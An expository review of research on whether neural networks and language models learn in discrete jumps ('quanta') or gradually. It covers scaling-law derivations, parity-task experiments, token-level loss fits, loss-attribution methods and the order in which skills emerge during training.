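Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found both kinds of learning in a single four-layer transformer. They trained it on strings of equations such as kc = f, in which each letter stands for an element of a mathematical group. The letters change meaning from one string to the next, so the network has to work out each answer from the earlier equations.

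The loss fell sharply when the network learned where to put equals signs and commas. It fell sharply again when the network learned to copy an answer from an earlier appearance of the same equation, and then from the reversed equation, using ck = f to answer kc. Two other methods improved more gradually and at the same time. One recognises the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as 0 does in addition. The other eliminates impossible answers, much as in Sudoku. The network learned to chain equations last, and reached only about 60% accuracy on problems that required it.

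Copying nearly meets the unity part of the claim. Todd and colleagues took each head's output from strings where copying was possible and inserted it into strings where it wasn't. For one head, this raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also helps with identity problems by lowering the logit of the identity element, so it does not correspond to a single skill.

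Identity problems also show a half-learned state. The network first learned to favour both letters in the question. If e is the identity, the answer to ex is x, so favouring e and x equally gives the right answer about half the time. The network got about 50% of these problems right at this stage, and learned to rule out e only after it had learned to copy. The improvement from ruling out e was gradual, which weakens the case for counting copying and ruling out e as two separate units.

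How much of the learning is sudden depends on which problems one counts. Exact and reversed copying could solve about 80% of the training problems, averaged over strings of different lengths. On problems where copying was impossible, the identity and elimination methods could solve about 68%, and the network learned both gradually. Yet Todd and colleagues report that overall accuracy on such problems rose abruptly, which they call a phase transition. A combined score can therefore look sudden even when each method's score rises steadily.

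## The quanta hypothesis: smooth loss as a sum of many small jumps

The total loss of a language model falls smoothly, although small models go through sudden changes such as the formation of induction heads. Michaud and colleagues reconciled the two by proposing that the smooth curve consists of sudden changes that are too small and too numerous to see. They called the unit of learning a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. Their hypothesis has three parts:

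- Prediction breaks down into separate quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Larger networks and longer training get further down the same list.
- The frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law.

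Together, the three parts give a prediction about the total loss.

### From frequencies to a power law

Suppose that predicting each token requires exactly one quantum, and that a random token requires the k-th most common quantum with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A token has a loss of b before the network learns its quantum and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

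L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

The excess loss (the part above a) is therefore proportional to n^(−α). If α is 0.4, a network with ten times as many quanta has about 40% as much excess loss, since 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.40.

| Quanta learned | Excess loss left, as a share of its starting value | Share of the remaining excess that the next quantum removes |
|---|---|---|
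| 10 | 31% | About 4% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.004% |

The last column shows why the jumps would be invisible. The next quantum removes a share of roughly α/n, so after the first few hundred, no single quantum noticeably changes the total loss.

To get a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum takes up the same number of weights. A network with N weights then learns a number of quanta proportional to N, and its excess loss is proportional to N^(−α). For data, they assumed that the network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of quantum k, so the number of quanta the network can learn grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α at 0.4, a network trained on ten times the data learns about five times as many quanta,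 and its excess loss falls to 52% of its previous value. The excess loss falls with the same exponent for training steps as for data if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

### Five hundred parity tasks in one network

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, which combines 500 sparse parity problems as subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, to select the subtask, followed by 100 task bits. The answer to each subtask depends on its own unknown set of three task bits. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so a training batch of 20,000 examples contained about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and about one of the rarest.

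During training, the loss of an MLP with one hidden layer plateaued and then dropped on each subtask. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly, as a power law. The same pattern appeared across network widths and amounts of training data. A network failed to learn a given subtask below a rough threshold of size or data, and learned it above that threshold.

The exponents matched the theory less well. Under the theory, a subtask ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn, but the measured factor was about 6.5. The loss therefore fell faster with training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The exponent for model size was lower than predicted when α was small and higher when α was large, perhaps because size affects how well a network trains as well as how much it can hold.

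Michaud and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They built the separate subtasks into the data, so the result cannot show that ordinary text has the same structure.

### What seven language models showed

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting the embedding tables. The average loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they left it out of the estimate.

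An exponent that small implies an enormous number of quanta. By the formula above, a network that had learned a million of them would still have about 30% of its original excess loss. About 1 in 40 million tokens would require the millionth quantum, so the sample of 10 million tokens would probably not contain an example. If the hypothesis is right, most of the quanta responsible for recent improvements in language models are too rare to study one at a time.

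The losses on individual tokens did not cluster around two values, as they would if every token had a loss of b before the network learned its quantum and a afterwards. Values near zero were the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between 1/32 and 1/1,024. This result alone does not refute the quanta hypothesis, because several next words are often possible, and even a perfect model would have different losses on different tokens.

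The way the losses changed with model size is a more serious problem. On some tokens, the loss dropped once, between two consecutive sizes, and otherwise stayed about the same, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe this difference with two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and a polygenic token depends on many. On this reading, most tokens are polygenic.

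Even the apparently monogenic tokens are uncertain evidence. Each model size was trained only once, so a sharp drop in loss could be due to the random seed. Michaud and colleagues point out that averaging several runs might turn such a drop into a gradual improvement.

### Does "polygenic" explain the gradual tokens?

The scaling law can still hold when tokens are polygenic. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 10%, one quantum doubles this to 20%, and another doubles it to 40%. Each doubling lowers the loss by ln 2, about 0.69, regardless of which quantum is learned first. As long as the effects add up like this, the total loss depends only on each quantum's average effect, and the derivation still works if those averages follow a power law.

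The idea is too flexible, however, as an account of individual tokens. Suppose the loss on a token is 4.0, 3.4, 2.9, 2.3, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4 in the seven models. An explanation that assumes at least one new quantum at each size fits these numbers perfectly, but so does a smooth curve without quanta. With no limit on the number of quanta, the idea can fit any falling curve. It is also too flexible for whole benchmarks, since Michaud and colleagues attribute gradual improvement to quanta spread widely along the list and sudden improvement to quanta close together on it.

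Calling a trait "polygenic" is informative in genetics because researchers can identify genes without looking at the trait. Quanta, however, have so far been inferred from the same loss curves they are meant to explain. Until someone identifies quanta independently, calling a token polygenic protects the hypothesis from an unfavourable result. Michaud and colleagues largely concede this. They write that their two categories assume the hypothesis is true, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

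"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to identify quanta independently by grouping predictions according to their gradients. Two predictions belong together if training on either would change the weights in a similar way, which suggests that the model uses the same mechanism for both. The paper applied this method to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with at least 90% confidence, and sorted them into 400 clusters. Many clusters made sense. One contained numbers that continued a numerical sequence, and another contained line breaks in text with fixed-length lines.

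The clusters are weak evidence for discrete units, because the sorting method puts every token into exactly one cluster whether or not the model has such units. Michaud made the same point in an interview, *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, and added, "Who knows whether this is even the right model for thinking about the networks." *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that the quanta this method finds often don't correspond to skills a person can interpret.

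The cluster sizes provided a rough numerical test. If α is 0.083, cluster size should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, more than twice α. With an uncertainty of 0.2, any predicted slope between −1.04 and −1.44 would have been consistent with the measurement. Yet ten times as many quanta would leave 91% of the excess loss if the slope were −1.04 and 36% if it were −1.44. When Michaud and colleagues tried the method on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, they measured about −1.1.

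Other researchers have nevertheless found the model useful for thinking about scaling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a law in which model size and the amount of unique text together limit how many quanta a model can learn, because rereading the same text teaches no new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds the condition that some architectures cannot express some quanta, and offers this as a plausible reason why more expressive architectures scale better. It still assumes that each token uses exactly one quantum, which is the part of the model that fits Michaud's token data worst.

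### Skills that compete for the same weights

The original hypothesis treats quanta as independent, so the time needed to learn one doesn't depend on the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a group that included Michaud, later found in *Physics of Skill Learning* that this fails even for two unrelated tasks. They trained an MLP on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. If the tasks were learned independently, the rare one should have taken about ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and it began to improve quickly only once the network had finished learning the common one. They named this the Domino effect.

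Their explanation depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam gives each weight its own step size, so all weights move by roughly similar amounts. SignGD, a simpler optimiser, uses only the gradient's sign, so all weights move by the same amount. Suppose the common task pushes a weight up with a strength of 10 and the rare task pushes it down with a strength of 1. The total is positive, so the weight moves up exactly as it would without the rare task. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's push fades. The rare task then determines the sign, and the weight moves down just as fast as it moved up.

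Liu and colleagues summarised this competition in an equation. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0, then

du_i/dt = −η · p_i·u_i / (p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + N₀)

where η is an effective learning rate and N₀ stands for effort wasted on noise. Each skill gets a share of the network's learning capacity in proportion to p_i·u_i, its frequency times what remains to be learned.

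With two skills and no waste, the equation has an exact solution. If the first skill is 100 times as common as the second, it is 90% learned at time 0.92 (in units of 1/η), when the second is 2% learned. The second reaches 90% at time 1.9, about twice as late. If the first skill is ten times as common, the second is already 21% learned when the first reaches 90%. Learning the skills one after another therefore requires very unequal frequencies. In the limiting case, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino model, the network learns one skill at a time and each takes equally long.

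The order also depends on how the network is built. In another experiment, an MLP had to square two numbers, x and y, but y was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn to square y as to square x. When Liu and colleagues split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, most runs learned both at about the same time, so the delay came from sharing weights rather than from the skill itself.

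In the quanta model, the time needed to learn the first n skills grows as n^(α+1), so the excess loss falls with the number of training steps S as S^(−α/(α+1)). In the Domino model, the time grows only as n, and the excess loss falls as S^(−α). On multitask sparse parity, the best Adam settings that Liu and colleagues tried gave exponents roughly between these two predictions.

These models keep skills separate but allow each one to be partly learned. In the Domino model, the level of a skill rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over its turn. The more detailed Geometry model, from which Liu and colleagues derived the equation, represents each skill as a direction in the space of weights. The network's level of skill is how far it has moved in that direction, which can take any value. When there are more skills than weights, the directions overlap, and progress on one skill can undo progress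 on another.

The Geometry model still produces power laws. With 1,000 skills and frequencies proportional to 1/k, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.34, the value reported for DeepMind's Chinchilla language models. The quanta model predicts an exponent of zero for the same frequencies. The match with Chinchilla may be a coincidence, but the result shows that skills that a network learns gradually can produce a power law in the loss, so the scaling law can't count as evidence for indivisible units.

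### Quanta with prerequisites

Skills may also depend on one another. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits at once. It began to learn the third just after it had finished the first two. To check that the third task was not merely harder, they replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, an equally complex task unrelated to the other two. The network learned this parity much later, so it must have been using the first two parities to compute the original third.

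*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), from the company Sakana AI, builds prerequisites into the theory. It defines the priority of a quantum as its demand divided by its conditional complexity. Demand is the share of examples that need the quantum, and conditional complexity is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network already has. For example, computing x⁸ directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number can compute it easily by squaring three times.

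Suppose 20% of examples need squaring and 50% need x⁸. Squaring has a complexity of 4, while x⁸ has a complexity of 50, which falls to 5 once the network can square. Squaring has a priority of 0.2/4 = 0.05 and x⁸ has 0.5/50 = 0.01, so the network learns squaring first, although fewer examples need it. The priority of x⁸ then rises to 0.5/5 = 0.1. In Michaud's original model, the network would always learn the more common skill first.

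The theory also suggests why the frequencies might follow a power law, which Michaud and colleagues assumed. If skills build on one another, there are more of them at each deeper level, and each is needed less often. If each level has twice as many quanta as the one above, and each quantum is needed about 1/2.3 as often, the frequencies follow a power law with α at about 0.2. Minniti and colleagues imposed such patterns on artificial tasks, and the loss fell with network size at close to the predicted rates. The exponent for the amount of data was less stable, and in all three runs it was much lower in the later part of the fitted range than in the earlier part.

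Minniti and colleagues used 64 separate parity tasks of unequal frequency to test whether averaging hides steps in the loss. The loss on each task dropped sharply, at a time that depended largely on the task's frequency. The weighted average fell much more gradually, with a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. This ratio shows how much averaging can hide, but it depends on how the experimenters spread the frequencies and doesn't measure how much averaging hides in language.

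A second experiment addresses the problem with polygenic tokens more directly. Each of 32 tasks combined two parities with NAND, an operation that gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. One parity was private to the task, and the other was shared by a group of eight tasks. If a network can compute only one of the two parities, the answer must be 1 when that parity is 0, but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1, giving a loss of one bit. The average loss should therefore be 0.5 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for a network that can compute neither parity and zero for one that can compute both.

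In the task that Minniti and colleagues singled out, the network learned the private parity at about step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps before it fell to zero. The theory gave the height of this plateau in advance, so the prediction could have failed. If researchers could calculate such levels for ordinary tokens, "polygenic" would become a testable description. But this was a single run, and Minniti and colleagues caution that a plateau at the predicted height does not prove that the network computes the two parities separately internally.

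By the same numbers, the effects of dependent quanta aren't additive. Whichever parity the network learns first lowers the loss by 0.31 bits, and the other then lowers it by 0.5. The original derivation left out this dependence on what the network has already learned.

Prerequisites are not fixed by the task either. In a two-level version, Minniti and colleagues made some tasks build on others and varied how often each kind appeared in training. When the dependent tasks were only slightly more common than the basic ones, the network always learned the basic task first. When they were five times as common, it learned the dependent task first in 73 of 96 cases, presumably by learning it directly. Changing the mix of examples can therefore change which units a network learns, even if every task stays the same. This is a problem for the idea that the prediction problem itself determines a single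 list of quanta.

### Looking for quanta in a trained network

Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta that nobody had built into the data. They used only 300 examples to train a three-layer transformer to write out numbers in English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each stretch of training, they measured how much the weight updates helped each prediction. They approximated these measurements with a small set of patterns. Each pattern either applied to a prediction or did not, and had its own curve over time.

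This gave 13 candidate quanta. Minniti and colleagues used them to build a simplified model with about a third of the transformer's weights, which predicted the same next word as the original 85% of the time. The candidates strengthened at different times, and their average growth closely followed the improvement in the transformer's loss, with visible steps. The method did not require sudden growth, so the steps are some evidence that quanta do grow suddenly. Rarer quanta also tended to develop later, as the theory predicts.

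The evidence for indivisible units is much weaker. Keeping only patterns that explained at least 3% of the variation in their layer gave 13 quanta, but a cut-off of 1% gave 22. The patterns explained 45% to 53% of the variation on new examples, while the same number of patterns free to vary in strength and sign explained 75% to 79%, so forcing each quantum to be either on or off discarded much of what the updates were doing. The simplified model also wrote out 46% of new numbers without error, compared with 70% for the transformer. All of these results came from one training run, and it is unknown whether another would give the same quanta.

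In a final experiment, Minniti and colleagues worked in the other direction. They wrote a program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta, and trained a small network to follow the program's structure. They then trained an ordinary ten-layer transformer to match both the small network's internal signals and the correct answers. The transformer's accuracy rose from 85% to 95%, and from 62% to 89% on numbers with zeros between other digits, such as 3,002.

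A sensible division into parts can evidently help a network learn. But the transformer trained on answers alone did not find an equally good solution, so the experiment is not evidence that networks divide tasks this way on their own. Minniti and colleagues had also not yet tried scrambled signals as a control, which would show whether the gain came from the program's structure or just from an extra training target.

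## Token-by-token evidence from language-model pretraining

Michaud and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so they couldn't tell whether any one model learned to predict a token suddenly. Wang and colleagues followed single tokens through training. In more than 110 runs, they trained models of 290 million to 6 billion weights on 1 billion to 300 billion tokens. The training text mixed Chinese, English, mathematics, books, papers and code. They treated each occurrence of a token separately, so the same word in two sentences has two loss curves.

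### One S-curve per token

Wang and colleagues fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid, the standard formula for an S-curve:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here t is training time and ℓ_post is the loss after the drop. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is the learning time, when the drop is half complete. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/λ units of time. For example, if a token's loss falls from 5 to 1 with τ = 100 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 4.6 at time 95.6, 3 at time 100 and 1.4 at time 104.4.

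They then tried to rebuild the overall loss curve from the learning times:

1. They computed how fast each fitted curve falls at each moment. This gives a pulse that peaks at the token's learning time.
2. They shifted all the pulses to the same centre and averaged them into one shared pulse, g.
3. They counted how many tokens had each learning time. This count, p(τ), is the learning-time spectrum.
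4. They placed a copy of g at every learning time and added the copies up.

The overall loss falls at time t at a rate of about ∫ p(τ)·g(t − τ) dτ. The rebuilt rate closely matched the real one for their 1.5-billion-weight model. They also trained a 19-million-weight model on four combinations of text and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The R² between the real and rebuilt rates was between 0.955 and 0.988, where 1 would be a perfect match.

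The spectrum was close to a power law, which explains the shape of the total. If the number of tokens learned per step falls 20-fold with each tenfold increase in training time, the loss still to be removed halves, because 10^(−1.3) ≈ 1/20 and 10^(−0.3) ≈ 1/2.

The model also learned tokens in a sensible order. On average, it learned those in general text first, then those in mathematics, then those in code. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that required hundreds of them.

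Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the amount of data on the horizontal axis, and then with model size. Both versions gave a similar match, but they compare separate training runs, so they aren't evidence of sudden learning within one model.

### How much the fits prove

The match is good evidence that different tokens improve at different times. If all tokens improved together, their learning times would cluster, and copies of a short pulse couldn't reproduce the long tail of the loss curve. Loss on the example tokens that Wang and colleagues plotted also fell at similar times in three runs with different random seeds, so the timing isn't just noise. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had already followed a million tokens through five runs and found sudden changes in loss that were consistent from run to run. In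 some of these changes, loss rose, so the model suddenly got worse at predicting a token.

The evidence that each token improves suddenly is weaker, because a sigmoid can also fit gradual curves. If λ is very small, the middle of the sigmoid is almost a straight line. If τ lies well before the start of training, the part of the curve that falls within training is almost exactly exponential decay, with no initial plateau. A good fit is therefore evidence of a jump only if the fitted drop is also narrow compared with the length of the training run.

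Wang and colleagues give a median sharpness of 0.313, which makes the middle 80% of a typical drop about 14 units wide, but they don't state the unit in their table. If it is a billion tokens, the drop takes up about 5% of the 300-billion-token run, which would count as fairly sudden. But if it is a hundredth of the run, the drop takes up 14%, which is harder to call a jump.

The R² values don't show how well the sigmoids fit single tokens, because they describe the total, where errors on single tokens can cancel. The paper's largest set of single-token plots contains five "high-signal" examples from each of ten stretches of training, so it shows that clear drops occur throughout training but not how common they are. Each fit also allows only one drop, so a token that improved in three stages would still get a single learning time. Wang and colleagues describe the sigmoid as a simple way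 to extract the main event from a noisy curve, not as an exact law.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* trained OLMo-2 models with several token budgets and found that the curves for single tokens were varied and often noisy, with no obvious shared form, but that power laws approximated a substantial fraction of them well. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, rejected power laws for single tokens after looking at representative curves. A fairer test would fit both formulas to part of each token's history and compare their predictions for the rest. Wang and colleagues have published the loss histories of a million tokens, so anyone could run this test.

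The median drop in loss (Δ) was 0.815, and it varied little between kinds of text. If this is in nats, the usual unit for loss, a typical drop multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3, for example from 20% to 45%. The model may have fully learned something that only narrows down the possible tokens, or partly learned to make a harder prediction. The loss curve looks the same in both cases, so the size of the drop can't show whether learning is all-or-nothing, as the discrete-learning claim holds.

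On the same reading, the fitted drops leave out most of the total fall in loss. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 11.5 on every token, so the typical token must have improved by far more than 0.8 over the whole run. Most of that fall comes in the unsettled period before the power law begins. The learning-time spectrum may therefore explain the long, slow part of training well but little of the earlier period, when the loss falls most.

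It is also unclear how many tokens lack a clear drop. Wang and colleagues put some tokens in an "unlearned" category, but their count comes from an artificial arithmetic task. There, the model learned 5,955 of 10,000 test examples within the recorded range in both of two runs. In at least one run, it learned each of the others too early to measure or had not learned it by the end of the range. A count for ordinary text would be more useful, because the discrete-learning claim is about most of what a network learns.

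We can't tell from any of these measurements whether a concept is learned as a single unit, since a drop in loss on one token could be the last of several changes inside the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy to predict only once the model has learned every regularity it depends on, so the regularity learned last determines when that happens. In Minniti and colleagues' two-parity task, however, learning the first part already lowered the loss. A sudden drop in loss could also occur while internal features grow gradually.

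### Changing the timing by changing the data

Learning times helped in choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a small reference model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens. They ranked passages by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking passages and fewer of the low-ranking ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

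This shows that the learning times contain information about which text helps at which stage. It isn't evidence that the learning is sudden, because passages on which the model is about to improve most would be good training material whether the improvement took ten steps or a thousand.

The artificial task, which gives a sharper test, was to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with ten levels of difficulty set by their length. Wang and colleagues resumed training at three points in a 400,000-step run and moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had learned early to examples it was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast from step 100,000, 3.4 times from step 200,000 and 5.6 times from step 300,000. The loss on individual examples dropped earlier but no more steeply. Extra examples that the model would normally learn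 much later helped little.

In another test, they assigned wrong answers to examples that the reference model had never learned, which made up 5% of the training data. This hardly changed the validation loss over the next 10,000 training steps, so the model was apparently not yet getting anything useful from those examples, as one would expect if learning happens in discrete steps. But a network learning sparse parity makes steady internal progress while its loss stays flat, and a test based on validation loss would miss such progress.

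### Splitting the loss by direction

If predicting a token takes several skills, the token's single loss curve can't separate them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate them by dividing each change in loss among directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed ratio of changes across all the weights, such as one weight rising by 3 for every 4 that another falls. They call the method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

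For a token x and a direction b, the method multiplies two numbers: how steeply the loss on x changes along b, and how far training moved the weights along b. In symbols,

change in loss along b ≈ (b·∇L(x)) × (b·Δw) + a correction for curvature

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on that token and Δw is the change in the weights. Suppose the loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and the weights move 0.1 that way. This lowers the loss by 0.2. If the slope along a second direction is +1 and the weights move 0.05, the loss rises by 0.05, and the two together lower it by 0.15.

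Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions using copies of the model saved at regular intervals. From each copy, they took the direction in which the average loss curved most, excluding the directions they already had. They dropped directions along which the average loss rose over training, because these mostly captured the weights swinging back and forth. They then grouped tokens whose loss had a similar history along the same direction.

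The researchers first tested the method on a task where they knew which skills were involved. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers and tracked 5,000 digits of its answers. Some of those digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. For each method, the table gives the highest share of these carry digits in any group it found, and the share of its groups whose curve bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened out.

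| What the grouping used | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a late bend |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among 50 single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with the saved copies in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |

Grouping by ordinary loss separated the digits by column but not by whether they received a carry, a distinction that POLCA recovered. The 51% from ordinary loss is close to what ignoring carries would give, since the tens and hundreds columns of random sums receive a carry slightly less than half the time.

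The last two rows of the table make POLCA's findings harder to interpret. Random directions separated the carries nearly as well as the chosen ones, though the groups missed more carries. Digits that need a carry evidently share a training history, but it shows up along many directions, so Kangaslahti and colleagues haven't located carrying in any single one. The late bends almost disappeared with random directions, so the choice of directions has a large effect on how many hidden breakthroughs POLCA reports.

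The definition of a breakthrough is also generous. A breakthrough is the moment when a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a moment. A group counts as having a hidden breakthrough if that moment comes late enough on average, however slight the bend. The researchers also excluded tokens whose loss rose along the direction in question, which removed 2,361 of the 5,000 digits on average.

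The choice of directions used to divide up a loss can produce steps by itself. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is 2 − x − y. Training raises x from 0 to 1 at a constant speed, then does the same with y, so the loss falls steadily from 2 to 0. Dividing this fall between x and y gives two separate drops, one in each half of training. Dividing it between the diagonals (x and y rising together, and one rising as the other falls) gives a steady fall along the first and no change along the second. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about the model gives a reason to prefer the one with steps.

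The researchers then trained a transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and analysed 12,600 tokens. They discarded 4 of 30 directions, and along 22 of the remaining 26 they found at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

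These descriptions have less support than the arithmetic ones, because English has no set of correct answers to check them against. A group qualified if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of its tokens, or 70% of the words at one of the three positions before them. The researchers then refined each label by hand after reading the ten most typical examples. Such groups are suggestive, but the rule is broad and can be met at any of four positions, so some groups whose tokens have little in common will also qualify.

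Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough suggests a naturally discrete category, which the model either knows or doesn't, "with little middle ground". The results don't support a claim that strong, because the ordinary loss on the same tokens changed smoothly, and by that measure the model passed through many intermediate stages. Researchers could test whether carrying is a unit by undoing the movement along a single direction and checking that the model stops carrying but still adds correctly in columns that need no carry.

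### The order in which abilities appear

Both of these studies start from tokens and look for skills afterwards, whereas *What do Language Models Learn and When?* starts from skills. It introduces 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. For example, one composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING" by adding "-ing" and then capitalising the result. The paper tests saved copies of models on these tasks. The models have 410 million to 13 billion weights and come from four families trained on different data.

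A task counted as learned when accuracy first passed 80%. Models learned the tasks in a similar order, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and then a long tail of harder and composite tasks. This agrees with one part of the quanta hypothesis, that different networks learn roughly the same skills in roughly the same order.

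Composite tasks usually appeared no earlier than either of their parts (54 of 76 cases). They appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If the order were random and there were no ties, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so the pattern is real. But the saved copies of the model were tens of billions of tokens apart, and a composite that appeared in the same copy as its parts counted as being in order.

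The pattern also doesn't require the parts to be discrete units. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 72% of the time. The parts would therefore pass the 80% mark before the composite even if all three accuracies rose smoothly. The 22 exceptions, in which the model reached 80% on the composite while still below 80% on one or both of its supposed parts, are more surprising on any view that treats the simple tasks as building blocks.

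The stable order depended on using a fixed pass mark. When the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the agreement between models dropped substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach a fraction of a low best score early without being able to do the task. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with all-or-nothing learning. If a model acquired each ability in one quick step and ended up near 100%, it would reach both pass marks at almost the same time. The difference between the two results suggests that many abilities improve slowly or stop partway. The study didn't measure how sharply scores rose, and its saved copies of each model were too far apart in training to show the details of a fast rise.

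The researchers also predicted a composite task's accuracy over training without using that task's own accuracy history. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it gave correct answers. They then predicted a held-out task's accuracy curve from the other tasks' curves, giving more weight to tasks with similar internal activity. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. Typical errors ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points.

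Predicting from simple tasks alone increased the average error by 13.5 points. The R² changed much less, and for the largest model it even rose from 0.84 to 0.86 while the error grew from 10 points to 24. The R² here is a squared correlation, so it can stay high when the predictions have the right shape but the wrong level. The composite tasks evidently share something that the simple tasks don't capture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a composite task is just the sum of its simple parts.

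A high R² of this kind also doesn't show whether learning was sudden or gradual. A straight line that rises throughout training has a squared correlation of 0.75 with a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway point. The method can't forecast new abilities either, because it uses internal activity from questions the model answered correctly. The model must already be able to do at least some of the task before anyone can use the method to reconstruct how it learned.

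## Abilities and features that grow gradually

Language models, like the small networks that grok modular addition, represent numbers partly as waves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. When they followed one model through pretraining, the waves strengthened smoothly from the start, with no plateau or sudden rise.

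### Measuring waves in an embedding table

The model was a transformer with about 300 million weights, trained for one pass over 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Its tokenizer has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so the embedding table has one row per number. Fu and colleagues applied a Fourier transform down these rows to measure the strength of the wave at each period. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave with period 10 repeats with the last digit.

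They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that can only add up weighted entries of the embedding, to predict a number's remainder after division by T. They scored it on numbers left out of the probe's training with Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

κ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. At the end of training, κ for the last digit (T = 10) was 0.85, which means the probe got about 87% of numbers right.

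The probe is necessary because a wave alone can mean very little. The counts of each number in the text contain the same waves, presumably because people favour round numbers. An LSTM trained on the same text had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer, yet a probe could not read the last digit from its embeddings. This could happen if a network placed the numbers along a line in order of size, then shifted each one slightly according to its last digit. The shifts would repeat every ten numbers and produce a wave, but the numbers ending in 3 would still be scattered along the whole line, so a linear probe couldn't separate them from the rest.

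In the transformer, wave strength and probe accuracy rose together for all three periods. When training ended, κ for remainders modulo 5 was 0.64 (about 71% correct), compared with at least 0.98 for each of eight existing models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. On this measure, the transformer had only partly learned the period-5 feature, which is evidence against all-or-nothing learning.

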